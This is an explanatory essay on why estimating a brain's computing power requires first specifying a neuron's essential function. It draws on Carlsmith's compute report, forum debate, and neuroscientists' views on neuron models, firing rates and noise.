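# Why the "essential function" of a neuron matters for comparing brains with computers

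## Neurons, transistors and the units used to compare them

People usually compare brains with computers by estimating how many transistors, artificial neurons or arithmetic operations are equivalent to one neuron. They then multiply by the number of neurons in a human brain to estimate how large a machine would match it. The estimates for a single neuron differ by far more than measurement error could explain.

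In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies their book on superhuman AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares allow at most 1,000 transistor operations for the work of one spike, the brief electrical pulse a neuron sends to other cells. Researchers at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem needed about 1,000 artificial neurons, the units of an AI network, to imitate a single simulated neuron from a rat's cortex, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021). Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) describes the view that one FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on two numbers, is enough to capture a spike's arrival at one connection between neurons.

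These figures conflict if they are read as measurements of the same quantity. A spike travels to thousands of connections, so at one FLOP each it takes thousands of FLOPs, and a chip needs thousands of transistors to carry out any one of them. The figures differ because each covers a different part of what a neuron does. Yudkowsky and Soares count only the sequential steps of passing on a pulse, and leave out whatever determines whether the cell fires. The Jerusalem group's figure covers the cell's entire conversion of incoming signals into outgoing spikes, with millisecond precision. The single FLOP covers one incoming spike and the small voltage change it causes. Every such figure depends on an assumption about the neuron's essential function, meaning the part of its behaviour that must be preserved for the brain to perform its tasks as well as it does.

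### How a neuron signals

A typical neuron has a cell body, thin branches called dendrites that collect signals from other neurons, and one long fibre called the axon that carries signals away. The axon divides at its far end, and each tip meets another cell at a synapse, a junction with a narrow gap. Most synapses are on the receiving cell's dendrites.

The signals are electrical inside the cell and mostly chemical between cells. Pumps in the cell's outer membrane keep the concentrations of sodium, potassium and chloride ions different on the two sides, which creates a voltage across the membrane. The membrane also contains ion channels, proteins that let particular ions through when they open. Some of these channels open in response to the voltage, which makes a spike possible. When the voltage passes a threshold, sodium channels open, and the ions that rush in raise the voltage further,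 opening more channels. Then the sodium channels shut, potassium flows out, and the voltage drops back. The spike lasts about two milliseconds. Spikes are all-or-nothing, so a stronger input usually produces more of them but rarely larger ones.

When the spike reaches an axon tip, it lets in calcium, which can trigger the release of a chemical called a neurotransmitter into the gap. Release is a matter of chance, and Carlsmith cites average probabilities from below 10% at some synapses to above 90% at others. The neurotransmitter binds to receptors on the receiving cell and channels open there, which raises the cell's voltage slightly at an excitatory synapse and lowers it slightly at an inhibitory one. Modellers usually represent all this chemistry with one number per synapse, the synaptic weight, which stands for the expected size and direction of the voltage shift. Weights change with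 past activity on both sides of the synapse, and much of learning seems to consist of such changes.

Dendrites carry these small shifts to the cell body, but they also affect how the shifts combine, so a neuron does more than add up its inputs and compare the total with a threshold. One reason is the NMDA receptor, which opens a channel only when neurotransmitter has bound to it and the voltage at that spot is already raised; at the resting voltage, a magnesium ion plugs the pore. Two inputs that arrive close together on the same branch can therefore produce more than the sum of their separate effects, because the first helps unplug the channels that the second needs. NMDA currents also fade slowly, so an input can affect how the branch responds to others that arrive well after it. Neuroscientists use the term dendritic computation for this kind of processing, which happens in the branches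 before anything reaches the cell body.

Some neurons also pass current directly to one another through electrical synapses, and some release neuromodulators, chemicals that spread more widely and act on whole groups of cells. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, send and receive signals too.

### How many neurons, and how often they fire

The usual count of 86 billion neurons in the human brain comes from a 2009 study of four men's brains. A second study used the same technique on the brains of five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, reworked the 2009 numbers and found that such a small sample can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion. Roberto Lent, who helped develop the technique and whose group did the second study, has since defended the 86 billion figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*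 (Lent, 2025). The disagreement hardly matters for comparisons with computers, because the estimates differ by less than a factor of two and almost everything else in the calculation is less certain.

Synapses are harder to count. Most of the estimates Carlsmith collected put the average neuron at 1,000 to 10,000 synapses and the whole brain at 1e14 to 1e15 (100 trillion to 1,000 trillion).

Informal sources often quote firing rates of 100 spikes per second or more, which is reasonable for a neuron firing near its maximum rate but far above the average. After each spike a cell needs a few milliseconds to recover, and AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* infers from those recovery times a ceiling of roughly 250 to 1,000 spikes per second for ordinary neurons. The best constraint on the average rate is energy. In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie estimated how much ATP, the molecule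 cells burn for fuel, the human cortex has available for spiking. AI Impacts repeats his calculation: 3.9e20 molecules a minute, at 2.4e9 molecules per spike, is enough for about 2.7 billion spikes a second across the cortex's 19 billion neurons. That is about one spike per neuron every six or seven seconds (Lennie's own figure is 0.16 per second). The rest of the brain uses more energy for its volume than the cortex does, and allowing for this raises the whole-brain average to about 0.3 spikes per second.

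Electrode recordings tend to give higher firing rates, partly because experimenters looking for active cells miss the quiet ones, but this bias doesn't explain the whole difference. *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking* (Levenstein and Okun, 2022) uses recordings from mouse sensory cortex made with a method that largely avoids the bias. It estimates that about 15% of the cells are practically silent and about 25% fire more than 10 times a second. The faster group alone brings the average above 2.5 spikes per second, and the fitted distribution implies an average near 7. However, mouse sensory cortex is one small region in another species, and Lennie calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes per second in the human cortex would take more energy than the entire brain normally uses. An average between 0.1 and 1 spikes per second therefore remains the better estimate for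 the human brain, with a real possibility that it is several times too low.

Most estimates of the brain's computing power are based on the number of spikes through synapses per second, which is the number of synapses multiplied by the average firing rate. One spike arriving at one synapse counts as one. The ranges above give a total between 1e13 and 1e15 per second. Carlsmith, who uses the same ranges, thinks an average rate of 10 spikes per second is unlikely but possible, and that rate would raise the upper end to 1e16.

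### The machine's side of the comparison

A transistor is an electronic switch in which the voltage on one terminal controls whether current can flow between two others. Engineers wire a few transistors together to make a logic gate, which outputs 0 or 1 according to a fixed rule about its inputs. A NAND gate, which usually takes four transistors, outputs 0 only if both inputs are 1. Engineers can build any digital circuit from NAND gates alone.

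Most processors keep their gates in step with a clock. During each clock cycle, signals run through a chain of gates and settle, and the chip stores the result as the starting point for the next cycle. A one-gigahertz chip completes a billion cycles a second. The term "transistor operation" is less precise than "clock cycle". It can mean one switch flipping once, in which case counting operations measures how much work the machine does. It can also mean one step in a sequence, during which any number of switches flip in parallel, and then the count measures how long the work must take. Yudkowsky and Soares use the second meaning, with hundreds of transistors changing state together at each of the 1,000 steps.

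The FLOP describes computation at a much higher level. Computers store many numbers in floating-point form, as a string of significant digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation. One FLOP is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers, commonly at 32 bits each, though AI hardware often uses 16 or fewer. FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs performed per second. The V100, a graphics processor that Carlsmith priced at around $10,000 in 2020, performs about 1e14 FLOP/s.

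Describing a brain's capacity in FLOP/s means that a machine with that many FLOP/s could do the same tasks, given the right software, enough memory and fast enough movement of data. It doesn't imply that neurons do floating-point arithmetic. In practice, machines often lack the necessary memory or data speed. When Eugene Izhikevich ran a very large brain simulation, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store its synaptic weights, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step, the interval at which a simulation updates its state.

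### From the artificial neuron to the simulated cell

Artificial neurons descend from a deliberate simplification. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts treated the nerve cell as a logical device that is either on or off, and in 1958 Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron added adjustable weights, so that a network of such units could learn. The modern version takes a list of input numbers x, multiplies each by its weight w, adds the products and a constant b, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function f:

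$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

A common choice of f returns the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. If f were linear, stacking layers of units would add nothing to what a single layer can compute, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

The formula does not include time. People who compare the unit with a biological neuron usually interpret its output as a firing rate, which is reasonable for some cells. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* describes a maggot neuron, with 130 inputs and 200 outputs, that fires faster the more the animal's body stretches. The amount of computation in an artificial neuron depends on its number of inputs, so a count of artificial neurons alone does not specify an amount of computing. A unit with n inputs needs n multiplications and about as many additions, so one with 100 inputs needs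 roughly 200 FLOPs and one with 10,000 inputs needs roughly 20,000.

Neuroscientists who want spikes, and want them at the right moments, use models in which voltage changes over time. The simplest in wide use is the leaky integrate-and-fire model, a point neuron: it ignores the cell's shape, adds up the inputs and fires at a threshold. Parepko, Shulepin and Nasybullin (2026), in *Single-Entity Spiking Neuron Models*, survey this family along with its more elaborate relatives. In its standard form,

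$$C\,\frac{dV}{dt} = I(t) - g\,(V - V_{rest}), \qquad \text{and if } V \ge V_{th}, \text{ then } V \leftarrow V_{reset}$$

Here V is the membrane voltage, I the incoming current, C the membrane's capacity to hold charge, and g the rate at which charge leaks away. The effects of recent inputs add up while those of older ones fade, and when V reaches the threshold, a separate rule records a spike and resets the voltage. The model keeps the timing of inputs and outputs but omits the ion channels, the shape of the spike and the dendrites. Variants restore a little of this detail, for instance by raising the threshold after every spike so that the cell fires less readily. Izhikevich's model adds a second equation for slow recovery and reproduces the bursts and other firing patterns of many real cell types, though it still doesn't represent any particular channel.

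The Hodgkin-Huxley model, published in 1952, does represent them:

$$C\,\frac{dV}{dt} = I - g_K n^4 (V - V_K) - g_{Na} m^3 h\,(V - V_{Na}) - g_L (V - V_L)$$

The three subtracted terms are the currents through potassium channels, sodium channels and a constant leak. Each g is a maximum conductance, and each voltage with a subscript is the one at which that current would stop. The quantities n, m and h lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the channels' gates have opened. Each follows its own equation, at a speed that depends on V. The spike, its height and the recovery after it all follow from the channels, without an added threshold or reset. In its basic form, the model has a single voltage for the entire cell, so it can't show different activity in neighbouring dendrites.

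A detailed biophysical model removes that restriction. The modeller cuts the cell into many short compartments, gives each its own voltage, channels and synapses, and lets current flow between neighbours:

$$C_j\,\frac{dV_j}{dt} = I_{j}^{syn} - I_{j}^{channels} + \sum_k g_{jk}\,(V_k - V_j)$$

The sum runs over the compartments k that touch compartment j. NMDA receptors can now act locally, as they do in a real branch, and a synapse's effect depends on its location. The rat neuron used to get the figure of 1,000 artificial neurons was a simulation of this kind. The model still treats channels as smooth averages over many molecules and leaves out most of the cell's internal chemistry.

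More detailed neuron models also have more parameters, and experiments supply values for few of them. The neuroscientist Shaul Druckmann told Carlsmith that a neuron may use a few dozen of the 200 to 300 known types of ion channel. He thought the technology for measuring the relevant properties had improved very little in twenty years. A detailed model can therefore have errors in parameters that a simpler model doesn't include.

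Neuron models can't be ranked on a single scale of detail, because a model can include dendrites but leave out changes over time. The dendritic neuron model in Parepko and colleagues' survey multiplies the inputs within each branch, adds up the branches and applies a threshold-like function, with no voltage dynamics. How faithful a model is to the cell is a separate question from whether the brain could keep its abilities without the details the model omits. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the question of which biological details a faithful emulation needs as central to the field and still unresolved.

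## The argument that a comparison must first say what the neuron does for the brain

The argument for specifying a neuron's essential function before comparing neurons with computer parts has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every physical part of a working system has some behaviour that makes no difference to the job it does there.
2. The cost of simulating the part depends on all the behaviour that the simulation reproduces, whether or not the job requires it.
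3. The cost of replacing the part depends only on the job, because a replacement can work in any way that gets the job done.
4. So the cost of simulating a neuron gives no exchange rate between neurons and computer parts until someone has specified the neuron's job.

The second and third premises concern different quantities. Simulation compute is the computation a given machine needs to reproduce a system's behaviour to a stated accuracy, so it depends on the machine and the accuracy. Replacement compute is the least computation needed to do the system's job by any method. A sufficiently accurate simulation is one such method, so replacement compute can't exceed the compute for that simulation. It could be slightly lower or a million times lower, and the premises don't establish how much lower.

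The Jerusalem group needed about 1,000 artificial neurons to simulate one biological neuron, but this does not necessarily mean that one biological neuron does as much useful computing as 1,000 artificial ones. St Jules (2021), in *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons to simulate a single*, took the figure as a sign that people might be underestimating the computing power of animal brains by up to about 1,000 times, although he warned that much of the extra complexity might not be useful. He was writing on an online forum, and two of the people who replied gave examples of why the warning matters.

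### A transistor, a leaf and a hurricane

Steven Byrnes, who writes about brain-like AI, compared the neuron to a transistor. In a digital chip, a transistor's job is to be on or off. But its current varies continuously with the voltages on its terminals, and Byrnes pointed out that even a first approximation of the physical device takes three equations with 22 parameters. Someone who simulated a chip in that detail would solve those equations over and over to find out whether each transistor was on or off, which a single bit can record. Nobody treats the amount of computation needed to solve them as a measure of what the transistor contributes to the chip.

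Carlsmith applies the same reasoning to whole processors. He imagines someone who doesn't understand the V100 graphics chip and estimates its power the way people often estimate a brain's, by counting one FLOP each time a small component could act. The chip has about 2e10 transistors and its clock ticks about 1e9 times a second, so the estimate is 2e19 FLOP/s. The chip's real capacity is about 1e14 FLOP/s, which makes the estimate 200,000 times too high. Using Byrnes's three equations for each transistor, instead of one FLOP per tick, would raise it further.

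His other example is a real simulation of the 6502, an old microprocessor that originally ran at about one megahertz. Programmers modelled it transistor by transistor. On a computer running at about one gigahertz, the simulated chip ran at about one kilohertz, so the computer used roughly a million clock cycles to simulate each cycle of the 6502. Other ways of emulating the chip may well need less computation, but a programmer has to know something about what the transistors are for to find one.

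In the other reply, Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on AI forecasting, asked what it means to call one neuron more computationally powerful than another. If it only means that simulating the neuron takes more computation, he wrote, then a leaf falling from a tree is more powerful than his laptop. Predicting where the leaf will land from its starting height and angle would take a huge calculation, but for most purposes a random spread of landing points centred directly below the leaf would do. Kokotajlo suggested that a similar shortcut might work for neurons, in which each simulated cell adds up the strengths of its recent inputs and fires with a probability that rises along an S-shaped curve as the total grows. A network of these cells wouldn't accurately reproduce a human brain's behaviour, but it might learn the same tasks and do them just as well.

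The leaf is a more extreme case than the transistor because it has no function, so we can't estimate what it would take to replace it. St Jules thought neurons were different in this respect. Depending on its synaptic strengths, a neuron can act as an AND gate, which fires only if all its inputs are active, as an OR gate, or as something more complicated. He proposed calling a biological neuron more powerful than an artificial one with the same number of inputs if it has more usable degrees of freedom. This is a better definition than one based on difficulty of simulation, because a brain could make use of the extra degrees of freedom. It also gives Kokotajlo most of what he wanted, since a degree of freedom can only be usable for some purpose.

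In Carlsmith's version of the example, forecasters may need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, but the hurricane can't run a payroll or play chess, as the supercomputer can with the right program. A simulation may need a lot of computation mostly because the machine's operations are a poor match for the physics of the thing it is simulating. The philosopher Rosa Cao describes a mismatch of this kind in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Rosa Cao, August 7, 2019* (2019), one of the interviews that Carlsmith conducted for that grant-making organisation. She observes that interactions between proteins simply happen in a living brain, whereas a digital computer has to calculate each one.

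### Four things "equivalent to the brain" could mean

Carlsmith uses an analogy about bridges to explain what an engineer can and can't learn from a brain. Suppose you want to build a brick bridge across a river, and you know of only one existing bridge there. If it is brick, you can count the bricks, find 100,000, and conclude that 100,000 is enough. You still won't know the minimum, because you have studied only one bridge. If the existing bridge is steel, you can try to work out how many bricks would do what the steel does. But that question makes little sense until you specify the requirements for the new bridge. It might only have to carry the same traffic, or it might also have to copy the old one's shape, or be something that local bricklayers could build.

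The phrase "FLOP/s equivalent to the human brain" is open in the same way, and Carlsmith sorts its possible meanings into four groups.

On the least restrictive meaning, the compute needed to replace the whole brain is the smallest number of FLOP/s with which any program could do the brain's tasks. Studying a brain can't establish this minimum, because examining one method of doing a task doesn't show how efficient the best method would be. Carlsmith describes it as the number of FLOP/s that superintelligent aliens would need if they had to use FLOPs. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, expected the brain to do at least some tasks by methods close to the most efficient possible, and to use most of its resources on those tasks. Carlsmith did not investigate this claim, but if it is right, the brain's workings are a better guide to the minimum than the bridge analogy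 suggests.

A second group of meanings also requires the program to resemble the brain on the inside, so the count includes processes that matter for the resemblance even if the task doesn't need them. It is hard to decide how much resemblance to require. A program could divide its work between two halves exactly as the brain's hemispheres do, but use the most efficient methods available within each half, however unlike the brain's. If that program qualifies as a simulation of the brain, the requirement adds almost nothing. If it doesn't, someone has to specify how much more detailed the resemblance must be, and Carlsmith found no way to do this that wasn't arbitrary.

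He doubts that the brain has only one algorithm, so "the brain's own algorithm" may not settle where to draw the line. He compares this to a person playing the video game Donkey Kong on a 6502 chip. An engineer could describe how the chip runs the game in terms of transistors, logic gates, the circuits that add numbers, or the overall architecture. All of these descriptions are correct, but each would lead to a different FLOP count for running the game "the way the 6502 does it".

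Third, one might ask for the FLOP/s of a system that could be produced by a particular process, such as human engineering, current machine learning, or a search resembling evolution. The count then includes the process's inefficiencies. For predicting when AI will match people, Carlsmith thinks the most relevant number in this group is the FLOP/s that the first human-built systems to do the brain's tasks will use. Estimating it requires forecasting what engineers will build, which is largely separate from neuroscience.

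The remaining meanings treat the brain as if it were already a computer. The simplest is the number of operations it performs per second, but this depends entirely on what one chooses to call an operation. Ion channels open and close far more often than spikes arrive at synapses, so someone who counts only the spikes has to explain why they leave out the ion channels. Carlsmith finds it more promising to ask how many FLOP/s would suffice for any useful task that a perfectly skilled programmer could get the brain to do. But it is unclear what programming a brain would involve. If it means talking to people and giving them things to read, the brain's own ways of learning limit what it can be made to do. If it includes adjusting the biology directly, the programmer might end up rebuilding the brain into a different device.

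Christiano proposed a useful check on all these meanings: apply them to a chip and see whether they give the number of FLOP/s it actually performs. For a V100 running a badly written program, the least restrictive meaning gives less than 1e14 FLOP/s, possibly much less, because a better program would do the same task with fewer operations. Requiring a resemblance down to the level of transistors gives 2e19. Under the third meaning, the answer depends on who rewrites the program and how skilled they are. Only the count based on a perfect programmer gives 1e14. The meanings differ by a factor of at least 200,000 for a chip whose design is fully documented, so some of the disagreement about brains would remain even if neuroscience were complete.

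A neuron's essential function matters most for machines that keep something like neurons, because their designers must decide how much each one has to do. A machine built differently need not have any part that corresponds to a neuron, in which case the amount of computation per neuron has no bearing on its design. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Erik De Schutter, September 17, 2019* (2019), the computational neuroscientist Erik De Schutter warns that people often confuse the question of how to build AI with the question of which features of the brain make it intelligent.

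### Why nobody can say how accurate a neuron model must be

Specifying a neuron's job is hard, even for a brain-like machine. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Eve Marder, May/June 2020* (2020), Marder, who studies a circuit of about 30 neurons in the stomachs of crabs and related animals, explains why progress in understanding neural circuits has been slow. Researchers can't know which details matter unless they know what the circuit is doing, and nobody knows that for most parts of the brain. She accepts simplification, but argues that a researcher who doesn't know what a piece of nervous system has to be able to do can't tell whether a simplified model has lost something fundamental. She has stayed with her small circuit partly because she knows what it does and can measure whether it is working. Better recordings alone may not solve the problem. Researchers who applied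 neuroscience's usual methods to a simulated microprocessor, with perfect access to every part, failed to recover how it processes information.

Neuron models have no agreed standard of accuracy. Ideally, a researcher would replace the real cell with the model and check whether the animal still did its tasks as well. Researchers cannot run that test when nobody knows which tasks the cell contributes to, so they use substitutes. One substitute is based on how much a neuron's response varies when the same stimulus is repeated. The researcher presents the stimulus many times, measures how much the cell's spikes vary, and accepts a model whose errors are no larger than this variation.

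The substitute works if the variation is noise, but some of it may be a response to things the experimenter isn't controlling. Carlsmith mentions recordings from the primary visual cortex of mice, where the same neurons carry information about both the picture and the animal's movement. A researcher who repeats the picture and ignores the movement could mistake the movement signal for noise, and would then accept a model that leaves it out.

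A high score also doesn't show that a model has captured the right things. The neuroscientist Stephen Baccus told Carlsmith that the usual statistical measures don't reflect what a signal means, so a model could score well and still miss a tiger in the bushes. Carlsmith similarly suggests that someone could predict a good deal about a conversation from statistics about common sounds, changes in volume and turn-taking, without being able to produce one meaningful sentence. A model could also get the meaning right and score badly. If it predicted "hello" when the speaker said "good day", it would look very inaccurate because the two share almost no sounds. According to the neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith, modellers in practice pick a measure and optimise for it, and no measure is uniquely correct.

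Marder gives an example of how the detail a model needs can depend on the neuron's job. An animal has to move smoothly between states, such as from a walk to a run, without falling over or ceasing to breathe. She says that if a neuron has eight types of ion channel and a model includes only three, the model's behaviour changes abruptly where the real cell's does not. A researcher who thinks the neuron's job is to keep a steady rhythm might be satisfied with the three-channel model. If the job includes changing pace, the same model could be inadequate, even though the cell and the data are the same.

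### Who decides what is essential

Cao argues that nobody can work out which biological processes are important without first choosing an input-output relationship and saying how the outputs have to come about. She doesn't believe that any one description of the brain's computations is privileged. One can imagine many models, each reproducing some kinds of behaviour, in some circumstances, to within some margin of error.

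Whether a neuron's essential function is arbitrary depends partly on what a function is, and philosophers of biology have two main accounts. On the selected-effect account, a part's function is whatever its predecessors did that led natural selection to preserve it. The heart's function is to pump blood, and its thumping sound is a by-product, because pumping kept earlier animals alive. On the causal-role account, which the philosopher Robert Cummins proposed in 1975, a part's function is whatever it does that helps explain how the larger system has some capacity, regardless of the part's history.

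The selected-effect account gives the wrong list of behaviours for a comparison with computers, although it has the obvious attraction that evolutionary history would already determine the list. Natural selection has preserved many things neurons do to stay alive, such as repairing themselves, that a chip does not need to copy. The account also has trouble with abilities too recent for selection to have shaped. Carlsmith's examples of tasks the brain can perform include solving new problems from the Putnam mathematics competition within six hours and reviewing a *Nature* submission within a week. A defender could reply that selection favoured a general ability to learn, which covers mathematics. That seems reasonable, but we would still have to define that ability before deciding which details of a neuron serve it.

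Cummins's account fits better because it starts from a capacity. In a digital chip, for example, a transistor contributes to arithmetic only by being on or off. In a radio amplifier, a transistor operates between on and off, and its continuous response carries the signal, so reducing it to one bit would ruin the sound. The physics is the same in both devices. A person chooses which capacity to ask about, but the circuit then determines what the transistor contributes to it, and the person can be wrong about that.

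Essential function is a stricter idea than causal role. A part has a causal role if it contributes to a capacity of the system, even if the system would perform just as well without it. The difference matters when mechanisms overlap. Suppose that either of two types of ion channel can keep a cell firing on time. Removing only one does no harm, so a modeller who tests omissions one at a time will conclude that both are dispensable, leave out both, and build a model that fails. Marder mentions a hypothesis that neurons have many channels with overlapping functions because the overlap helps them change state smoothly. If it is correct, modellers have to test combinations of omissions, and the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of details.

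The choice of capacity can also depend on what someone values. Carlsmith asks only about tasks, meaning specified relationships between inputs and outputs. He sets aside consciousness, moral status and personal identity to the extent that they consist in something else. An emulation that had to preserve someone's identity might need to include more details of their brain, and they couldn't find out whether it does by testing its task performance.

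### Why the argument does not show that neurons are simple

The first premise, which the transistor example illustrates, requires only that some of a neuron's behaviour be irrelevant. This would be true even if the brain depended on nearly all of that behaviour, so the premise doesn't imply that neurons have simple functions.

Cao also gives a reason to doubt that neurons resemble transistors in this respect. Digital computers are fast and reliable because they ignore most of what happens inside them. They respond only to whether a voltage is above or below a threshold, and engineers work hard to protect that variable from physical disturbances. Nothing protects the brain's working parts from its chemistry in this way, and Cao thinks that the brain exploits the chemistry to compute efficiently. Activity that engineers would suppress as interference in a chip could therefore be part of a neuron's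 function. This weakens the analogy, but Cao thinks that a model containing only the processes that matter for some set of cognitive tasks might not take much computing power to run. She knows of no principled way to identify those processes.

Byrnes thinks that neurons have fairly simple jobs and that a neuron's useful function is always simpler than the neuron itself, but he thinks the size of this gap varies. He thinks it is widest in the cortex and thalamus, where he locates the algorithms behind language, science and common sense. He expects a smaller gap in parts of the brainstem and in microscopic worms, which in his view have so few neurons that they must use every quirk in how those neurons respond. If he is right, even biological neurons can't all be converted into computation at a single rate.

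Carlsmith warns that a count based on the wrong components may also be far too low, because nobody has checked that a model at that level could do the task. Suppose someone measured the average switching rate of each transistor in a V100 and built a model that reproduced those rates with random switching. The model would take little compute to run and would match a great deal of data, but it couldn't add two numbers. A brain model that reproduces average firing rates might be adequate or might fail in a similar way, and the fact that it needs little compute isn't evidence either way.

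A model that did the neuron's whole job with little computation would support a low estimate. For this reason, Kokotajlo eventually accepted that the Jerusalem result had some bearing on the dispute. He said that if one artificial neuron had been enough to imitate the cell, that would have set an upper limit on the cell's useful complexity. The researchers needed far more than one, so the result didn't set that limit, which counts slightly in favour of complex neurons. He thought this was only weak evidence because nearly everything in biology is hard to simulate, so he would have predicted the difficulty anyway.

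With so little direct evidence, estimates depend heavily on people's starting assumptions. Carlsmith noticed that some of the experts he interviewed begin with simple models that have had some success and want strong reasons to add detail, while others begin with the full biological complexity and want strong reasons to remove any. Stephen Larson, who works on simulating a nematode worm, prefers to plan for the most demanding case while the matter is unsettled. Either approach can be sensible as a research method, but an estimate of the brain's computing power predicts what the research will eventually find, and neither starting point should be trusted by default for that purpose. The burdens of proof also differ, because one working model would be enough to show that a simple neuron suffices for a task, while showing that the task requires a complex one means ruling out every simpler model,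 including those nobody has thought of yet.

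## The case that a neuron's useful work is simple

People who think a neuron's essential function is simple usually accept that the cell is enormously complicated, but they argue that most of the complication serves some other purpose. The economist Robin Hanson makes this argument in *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*, where he compares two ways of building a machine as intelligent as a person. Ordinary AI research has to find algorithms to replace nearly everything useful a whole brain does. Brain emulation, which copies a brain cell by cell, only needs models to replace what each cell does for the brain, which is to take in signals, change its internal state and send signals out. Much of a cell's other machinery helps it reproduce and defend itself against predators, which a model of the cell doesn't need to do.

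Hanson offers two pieces of evidence that the remaining job is simple. Researchers have emulated some of the brain regions that first process sights and sounds, and the cells there seem to do something fairly simple for the brain. He adds that most cells in most organs do something fairly simple for the body. The comparison with other organs is weak because the brain specialises in processing information, so we would expect any cells with complicated information-processing jobs to be there. The evidence from sight and sound is better, but it covers only regions that do early sensory processing.

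Hanson calls his conclusion a bet. It would be wrong if evolution had built intelligence out of very complex cells that couldn't be simplified without destroying the intelligence. He also doesn't think simple cells would make a simple brain, since people do a very wide range of tasks and that may take a complex system. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador takes a similar view in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Anthony Zador* (2019). He doubts that biologists have missed any major component of the brain, and suggests that 500 million years of evolution may just have produced a very clever wiring diagram.

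### Only the signals a cell sends can affect the rest of the brain

Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion without assuming anything about what evolution was doing. He credits the idea to Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who was then advising Open Philanthropy. Suppose a protein inside a neuron changes shape thousands of times a second. If this never affects the signals the neuron sends, no other cell can respond to it, and it can't affect what the person says or does. A model that sends the right signals in response to the signals it receives would therefore do the neuron's whole job, whatever else it left out. These signals include neuromodulators and currents through electrical synapses as well as spikes.

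This lets a modeller ignore a great deal of chemistry, but the rule that turns incoming signals into outgoing ones could still be very complicated. Several of the experts Carlsmith interviewed thought this unlikely because so little information passes through a neuron. If a neuron has 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, each receiving one spike per second, and the timing of a spike matters to the nearest millisecond, then each spike carries about 10 bits and the neuron receives 10,000 to 100,000 bits per second. Carlsmith supposes that it sends out about 10 bits per second.

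Turning a small input into a small output can still take a lot of computation. Carlsmith's example is RSA-240, a number about 800 bits long that is the product of two primes. Finding the primes took roughly 900 years of processor-core time, spread over many machines. Neurons don't appear to be factorising large numbers, and Carlsmith suspects that the argument from limited information is a good one. But he couldn't find a way to convert bits per second into FLOP/s, and he asks others to try.

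### Why an intelligent algorithm might need simple parts

In the discussion of St Jules's post, Byrnes argues that the algorithms behind human common sense, science and language must be built out of "really specific and legible operations", and that a neuron's full input-output behaviour is unlikely to match any such operation. In his favourite paper on the role of dendrites, they compute little more than ANDs and ORs on their inputs. He thinks dendrites probably do other things too, but he takes the paper as a sign of what their useful work looks like.

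The AI researcher Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that, to a computer scientist, the Hodgkin-Huxley model doesn't look like a useful building block, and that it is hard to think of a function it helps to compute in a way that simpler building blocks can't. Artificial networks offer some support for this. Zador recalls that researchers once thought the units had to use a smooth S-shaped function, and then found that functions made of straight segments worked too. He says the main requirement is that the output should rise with the input. If biological neurons are similar, the details of how a cell produces its spikes may matter very little.

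This reasoning also explains why Byrnes exempts microscopic worms and some brainstem circuits. A worm doesn't run a large learning algorithm. It needs rules such as doing something slightly less often in the cold, and an odd feature of one cell's response could supply such a rule. Neurons also seem to store information by changing which genes are active. Byrnes expects this to matter a good deal for simulating worms but not much for understanding human intelligence.

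Byrnes's exceptions seem to conflict with another argument for simple neurons. Two of Carlsmith's experts, a physicist and a neuroscientist, pointed out that the earliest neurons probably did very simple things, and that evolution tends to recombine parts it already has. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone* (2020), Marblestone, a neuroscientist then at Google DeepMind, gives the example of a primitive synapse that moves part of a jellyfish when dopamine arrives. Genes have to build such parts reliably from a fairly short specification, so the parts can't depend on every molecule. This argument suggests that simple animals should have the simplest neurons, whereas Byrnes expects those animals to make the most use of each cell's peculiarities. Both could be right if a worm's neurons have many quirks that matter but each quirk does something elementary. A worm neuron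 would then be hard to describe but wouldn't need much computation.

### What the brain's tolerance of noise implies

Ion channels open and close partly at random, which can shift a spike by milliseconds, and a spike that reaches a synapse often fails to release any neurotransmitter. People think normally despite this noise. Anders Sandberg, who studies brain emulation, argues that a brain whose functioning depended on such small-scale details would behave erratically. If he is right, a model doesn't need to reproduce those details exactly.

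Simulated networks can be much more sensitive than this. Carlsmith's endnotes for Open Philanthropy cite a test in which Izhikevich and the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman changed one spike out of millions in a large simulation. Within half a second, the network's firing had completely reorganised. They thought individual spikes might be too volatile to carry information, so that only statistical patterns of firing matter, or every spike might help determine the brain's state and the details of what the animal does next. To support the second interpretation, they cited experiments in which people could feel the stimulation of a single touch fibre and rats changed their behaviour when experimenters stimulated a single cortical neuron.

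Those experiments show that the brain can notice activity in one cell, but a person could feel an impulse equally well if it came a millisecond later. Better evidence for precise timing comes from barn owls, which locate a sound by comparing when it reaches each ear. Some of the owl's neurons change their firing rate when the difference in arrival time shifts by less than 10 microseconds, although this precision could come from pooling many imprecise inputs. Carlsmith guesses that firing rates are enough in many parts of the brain but not all. Zador thinks that spike timing matters, and that only the details of how the cell generates spikes can be left out.

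Noise also limits how precisely a model has to store its numbers. The neuroscientist Christof Koch doubts that a neuron's voltage has more than about 100 distinguishable levels above the noise, which corresponds to 6 or 7 bits. Estimates for the strength of a synapse are mostly lower, and some researchers think that certain synapses have only two distinguishable strengths. Carlsmith therefore guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be adequate. Each operation then needs less computing power, but the number of operations stays the same. Several experts told him that noise should also limit the total amount of computation, but he didn't see how to calculate that limit.

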